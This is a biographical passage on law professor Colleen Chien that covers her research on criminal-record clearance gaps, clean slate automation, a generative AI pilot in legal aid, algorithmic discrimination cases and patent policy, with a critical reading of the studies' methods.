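In November 2020 Chien joined President-elect Biden's review team for the Commerce Department. The team had 20 members, according to Santa Clara University (2020). Such teams report to an incoming administration on an agency's problems, rules and staffing. Chien had primary responsibility for the USPTO. Bloomberg Law's *Biden Taps Former Obama IP Aide for Commerce Review Team* (2020) noted that she had signed a letter opposing the STRONGER Patents Act, a bill to strengthen patent owners' rights.

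She then took a part-time job in the Commerce Department. Santa Clara University's *Santa Clara Law Prof. Colleen Chien Named Senior Counselor to U.S. Commerce* announced in May 2021 that she would be a senior counselor in the department's Office of General Counsel while continuing to teach. She worked on job growth and access to innovation. The announcement gave no end date, but the job had probably ended by the time she moved to Berkeley in 2023. A Berkeley Law podcast page from about then, *Professor Colleen Chien on Patents, Equity, and Racial Justice*, lists Commerce among the places she had worked and describes only a USPTO post as current.

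Berkeley Law's page lists that post as "Marion Croak Distinguished Scholar". "Marion" is almost certainly a misspelling of "Marian", as in Marian Croak, the engineer known for her work on Internet calling. The page doesn't include the appointment's start date or planned end date.

### The mentoring study

Chien also founded the Innovator Diversity Pilots Initiative, a grant-funded research program that tests ways to bring more people into inventing. In one of its studies, she, Jillian Grennan and Jason Sandvik examine formal mentoring inside companies. In April 2025 Chien wrote that they had followed seven cohorts with 633 mentees among more than 20,000 employees. She reported that mentoring improved retention and job satisfaction and increased inventive output, most of all for people from underrepresented groups.

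Her public summaries do not give the size of these effects or explain how the researchers chose their comparison group. The choice matters because employees who seek out a mentor may be more ambitious than their colleagues, and managers may pick people who are already doing well. Either group might have invented more even without mentoring. Choosing mentees by lottery from among the applicants would address this problem. Comparing mentees with similar colleagues before and after the program would also help, though it could miss differences in ambition that do not appear in personnel records.

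Chien also wrote that the study "suggests targeted mentorship boosts firm-wide innovation". That is a stronger claim, because the mentees were only about 3% of the employees studied. If they were average inventors and mentoring doubled their output, total output would rise by about 3%. A much larger increase would mean the mentees were unusually productive or the benefits had spread to their colleagues.

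## Criminal records, artificial intelligence and the move to Berkeley Law

While still at Santa Clara, Chien began to study people who never get the legal relief they qualify for. She credits the idea to Jessica Jackson, a Santa Clara student who had described prisoners held past their release dates as a data problem. The idea led to a series of studies of what Chien called the second chance gap, the difference between the people eligible for relief from a criminal record and those who receive it. She also applied the term to shorter sentences and restored voting rights.

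### Measuring the second chance gap

Every state lets some people clear parts of a criminal record, but usually only if they petition for it. A record can keep someone out of a job or an apartment even if the charge ended in a dismissal or an acquittal.

The simplest measure of the gap is the share of eligible people who have not received relief, which Chien (2020) called the "uptake gap" in *America's Paper Prisons*. If 60 of 1,000 eligible people have had their records cleared, the gap is 94%. It is hard to calculate because cleared records disappear from public view. Someone who searches the records afterward will find the 940 eligible people who remain but not the 60 who got relief.

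Chien therefore also used a "current gap", the share of people with records who appear eligible now but have not received relief. If 10,000 people in the example still have records, the current gap is 940 out of 10,000, or 9.4%. A small current gap may mean that a state clears records efficiently, or that its law makes few people eligible.

Chien relied mostly on government counts to measure the uptake gap. When California legalized recreational marijuana, it let people petition to reduce or clear old convictions. An estimated 218,094 cases qualified, but by March 2018 people had filed only 6,251 petitions, less than 3%. President Obama's clemency program shortened more than 1,700 federal sentences, but of the 2,687 prisoners who appeared to meet all its published criteria by the program's end, only about 92 benefited. Experts blamed a lack of central administration, uneven use of the criteria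 and a backlog that left 7,881 petitions pending when the program closed. Uptake of conviction clearing was below 10% in most of the states Chien examined, but roughly 25% to 30% in Oregon, Iowa and Rhode Island.

Chien estimated how many Americans now have charges on their records that did not lead to a conviction and that they could clear. Checkr, a background check company, gave her about 60,000 anonymous criminal histories from all 50 states. Her team worked out each state's rules for clearing such charges, then wrote a program to apply them. After weighting the results by state, the team found that about 35% of the people had something they could clear, and 22% could clear everything. Some 80 million American adults have records, so 35% would be 28 million people. Chien's estimate was 20 to 30 million.

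Most people in the sample were applying for gig work, such as driving for Uber, but Chien found roughly similar eligibility in more representative data from a handful of states. The estimate may be too high because the records did not show who had died or moved away or, in many cases, who owed disqualifying court debts. But it also leaves out everyone whose only clearable records are convictions. The estimate is good evidence that the number is in the tens of millions, but not of a more exact figure.

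Chien attributed the gap to court debts, people not knowing they qualified, costly and complicated petitions, and court data that was often incomplete. Her main remedy was to have the state clear eligible records automatically, as "clean slate" laws do. But a computer cannot confirm that someone qualifies if the outcome of the case is missing from the file. Chien called the people left out for this reason the "second second chance gap".

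She also warned that clearing only minor records could have mixed effects on racial disparities. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group have records, as do 20 of the 100 people in another. The state clears 15 people's records in the first group and 10 in the second, where a larger share of the offenses were minor. The gap between the groups shrinks from 30 people to 25, but the first group's share of all people with records rises from 71% to 78%. If an employer rejects all applicants with records, a larger proportion of those rejected will then come from the first group.

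When the article came out, Chien and a team of Santa Clara students, researchers and data analysts launched the Paper Prisons Initiative to estimate the gap in each state, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Study measures gap between availability and delivery of "second chance" relief*. The initiative later studied related subjects. In an early draft from April 2025, Chien and the criminologist Robert Apel found that employment rose in states that stopped suspending driver's licenses over unpaid debts, and that stronger reforms had better results.

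The initiative also built an online tool showing racial disparities in prosecution and sentencing in all 58 California counties. The state's Racial Justice Act lets defendants use such statistics to challenge a charge or sentence. In October 2026, however, a state appeals court ruled that one defendant's figures on murder prosecutions were not enough for the initial showing the law requires, according to the Paper Prisons Initiative's *California Racial Justice Act Decision Examines the Statistical Comparisons*.

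### Does automatic clearance work?

In *Clean Slate, Dirty Data*, Chien (2025) tested how well automatic clearance of criminal records worked. Twelve states had passed clean slate laws by then. She studied older, simpler laws that hide charges not leading to a conviction. The software mostly follows fixed rules, such as hiding any charge that a court dismissed. Chien contrasted this software with programs that predict who will commit another crime, because the clearance software automates a benefit rather than a penalty.

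She studied commercial background checks, again mostly for gig jobs, in Connecticut, Nebraska, New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. The checks dated from 2017 to mid-2018 and from early 2021. On average, 2% of the checks in these states showed a record that the law required to be hidden. In six states without such laws, about 35% of checks showed records of the same kind.

Many people had no eligible records to hide, so the 2% is not a failure rate. To estimate what share of eligible records the states had cleared, Chien compared checks from before and after the law changed in the two states with enough data. In Pennsylvania, the share showing eligible charges fell from 7.2% to 2.1%. If the people checked in the two periods were otherwise alike, the state had cleared about 71% of eligible charges. In Nebraska, the share fell from 16% to 5.3%, which implies that the state had cleared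 about two-thirds.

These figures are rough, because nobody outside the government can see the cleared records. But petitions typically reach fewer than 10% of eligible people, so automation would be a large improvement even if the true rate were half Chien's estimate.

The missed records could be the fault of the state or of the background check company. To find out, Chien's team looked up 400 Pennsylvania court records that Harvard researchers had earlier found online even though the law required them to be hidden. In 2024, 48% were still online, so the courts were responsible for at least some of the failures. This figure is a poor guide to how often the courts fail overall, because the team checked only records that the courts had already failed to hide once.

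Messy data was one likely cause of the failures. Courts recorded dismissals in many ways, including the misspelling "Dismisse", which a program looking for "dismissed" could miss. South Carolina had almost no failures. Its local courts can clear these cases without waiting for a higher court's order, which may have helped, though one state is too few to tell.

The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for these laws, paid for the study. Its *New Research Shows Automated Sealing for Non-Conviction Records Works* puts the first finding under the heading "Sealed Records Stay Sealed". That heading is too generous, because about three in ten eligible charges in the study may have remained visible. Chien called for regular government audits, free access to one's own record and a simple way to report mistakes. She also wanted background check companies to delete outdated records.

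### Telling people their records are clear

People who do not know their record has been cleared may not benefit, and some may never apply for a job they could now get. Chien cites a survey of people with records in three clean slate states, in which more than half had not heard of the law.

People who successfully petition to clear their records tend to earn more afterward, but studies of automatic clearance have not found the same gains. Chien (2026), in *Paper Prisons' Digital Juneteenth Pre-Pilot*, suggests that the difference may lie in whether people know their records have been cleared. Another possibility is that people who petition are already more determined to find better work. A randomized trial of notices, the kind of experiment Chien had urged the patent office to run, could help settle the question. If people who receive a notice earn more than similar people who do not, lack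 of knowledge was part of the problem.

In January 2026 Chien announced such trials with the Santa Clara County Public Defender's Office, which she called "Santa Clara PD". The Paper Prisons Initiative's *Advancing "Digital Juneteenth" with the Santa Clara County Public Defender* (2026) confirms that "PD" here means the public defender, not the police. The project is named after Juneteenth, the holiday marking the day in 1865 when enslaved people in Texas learned that they were free. The first trials are to compare messages and ways of delivering them, and later ones are to measure effects on people's lives.

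Before the trials, the team emailed 63 people to test the procedure. Fifty emails got through, and 21 of those recipients (42%) replied. Twelve of them asked for more help, such as a letter to show employers. The test had no comparison group, and Chien said the numbers could not be generalized. About 130,000 people in the county are due a notice, and she expects reaching them will almost certainly involve AI, "with all the governance questions that raises". As of November 2026, the Paper Prisons Initiative had listed no trial results on its news page.

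### Berkeley

Chien moved to Berkeley Law in 2023, the year she said goodbye to Santa Clara. The Paper Prisons Initiative's *Professor Colleen Chien on Innovation, Equity, and Racial Justice* (2024) is dated July and says she had "just joined", but it appears to repost an older podcast announcement. Legal Talk Network's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* (2024) had already placed her at Berkeley in June.

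She became a faculty co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, which runs research, courses and conferences on intellectual property, privacy, AI and other areas of technology law.

By fall 2025 Chien was teaching a class called AI Law and Governance. That spring she had started a biweekly discussion series, AI & Society, with the computer scientists Deborah Raji and Irene Chen. The sessions pair people from different fields. At one, a sociologist and an engineering professor discussed *The Ordinal Society*, a book about how data is used to rank people. Another covered AI in education, and the last of the year presented a statewide database of police misconduct that researchers had built partly with machine learning.

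In January 2026 Chien announced a project on "tech bono" with Chris Wiggins, a data scientist at Columbia. The project is about how technologists could adopt something similar to lawyers' tradition of free public service, known as pro bono work.

### Generative AI in legal aid

Chien's best-known AI study tested whether chatbots and similar tools could help legal aid lawyers, who represent people too poor to pay. It addressed the access-to-justice gap, the difference between the legal help people need and the help they can get. According to the study, low-income Americans lack adequate help with 90% of their civil legal problems.

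Chien wrote *Generative AI and Legal Aid* with Miriam Kim, a partner at the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and a fellow at the Berkeley center. They surveyed 202 legal aid professionals and gave 91 people one to two months of free access to paid AI tools. The tools included ChatGPT-4, Claude 3, the legal assistant CoCounsel and Gavel, which automates legal documents, according to Law360's *Gen AI Shows Promise — And Peril — For Pro Se Litigants*. A randomly chosen group also received "concierge" support, which included office hours, individual help and examples from colleagues.

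Afterward, 90% of the participants said they had become more productive. But only a quarter reported a medium to high increase, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*.

These are the participants' own impressions. A lawyer who gets a draft in one minute and spends an hour correcting it may still remember the tool as saving time. Everyone in the pilot had the tools, so there was no comparison group without them. Random assignment could show whether the extra support helped, but not how much time the tools saved or whether clients got better help. The pilot also used models from early 2024, and newer ones are far more capable.

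Chien and Kim published 100 examples of useful tasks from the pilot, with the prompts and results. But they thought better tools for lawyers might bring only modest gains. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025), they saw more potential in tools that serve the public under legal aid lawyers' direction, because these could reach people whom no lawyer has time to see. They suggested voluntary certification for legal aid chatbots and "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators would relax some rules for supervised trials.

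Legal aid groups have since taken up AI quickly. Everlaw's *Access to Justice AI landscape* reports that 74% of legal aid professionals in a May 2025 survey said they used AI at work, and 40% of those used it at least weekly. In a separate Everlaw survey of the wider profession, 37% were using generative AI. Everlaw sells legal software, and its legal aid survey had just over 100 respondents, according to Law360's *Most Legal Aid Groups Are Using AI Tools In Their Work*. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer. Legal Aid of North Carolina's chief innovation officer called AI "a force multiplier" in LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025), but neither survey measured results for clients.

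Public defenders, who represent people accused of crimes, seem more cautious. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people with experience in public defense, 59% of whom had not used AI professionally. Interviewees cited cost, office rules, poor results and above all confidentiality as obstacles, since many tools send data to outside servers. They saw the most promise in sorting through evidence such as large volumes of digital records, and the least in courtroom work and defense strategy. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but it suggests that many offices would need secure tools before they could copy the legal aid pilot.

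### Algorithmic discrimination

Chien has also studied what happens when software makes unfair decisions about people. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 American lawsuits, complaints and government actions over algorithms used in areas such as housing, hiring and insurance. They argued that computer scientists had developed many mathematical definitions of fairness but few tools that investigators could use in a case. They identified five gaps:

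- **Less discriminatory alternatives.** A company can defend a practice that hurts one group more than another by showing a business need for it. That defense fails if a less discriminatory method would work about as well. Such alternatives probably often exist, but there is no efficient way to find them.
- **Cascading bias.** One biased score can feed into many other decisions.
- **Measuring the harm.** Courts want evidence that a disparity is large, unlikely to be chance and caused by the practice in question. This is hard to establish for a complex system such as Facebook's ad delivery.
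- **Missing information.** Companies may withhold records or keep poor ones, and people may not know that an algorithm judged them. Most research assumes full access to the data.
- **Unknown race or sex.** Many companies do not record these. Investigators can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the errors carry over into every later calculation.

A case against SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants for landlords, illustrates cascading bias. Applicants in Massachusetts said its scores were unfair to Black and Hispanic people and to those with housing vouchers, which help low-income tenants pay rent. SafeRent's scores drew on credit scores, which tend to be lower for these groups, partly because of past discrimination in lending and housing. The applicants also argued that SafeRent failed to account for vouchers, which make payment of the rent more certain whatever the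 tenant's credit history.

To trace the harm, an investigator would have to separate the disparity already in the credit scores from whatever SafeRent added. Correcting SafeRent's formula would not change the credit scores, which other landlords, insurers and employers could keep using. Chien and colleagues note that criminal records can spread harm in the same way. A dismissed charge that a state fails to hide could count against someone in several automated decisions.

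SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores applicants with vouchers. Several other cases also settled, but a settlement does not establish that the accusations were true. In another case, New York investigators found no unlawful discrimination in Apple Card lending. The 15 cases are only those the search found, so they show the kinds of problems investigators face but not how common each is.

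### Pricing and patents

Chien and Yixiang Xu's article "Surveillance Pricing: Inclusion or Exploitation?", due to appear in the *California Law Review*, addresses surveillance pricing, the use of data about a customer to set that customer's price. A store could use the same data to include people, by offering a discount to someone who could not otherwise afford a product, or to exploit them, by charging more to someone whose searches suggest an urgent need.

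Chien has also written about AI and patents with Christopher Cotropia, who had earlier criticized the figures she used on patent trolls. In 2024, the *Financial Times* covered their paper on the role of generative AI in improving patent quality. Chien had told the Senate in 2019 that examiners were missing relevant scientific articles. AI might help find them, but it could also make weak applications cheaper to write, leaving examiners with more of them to read.
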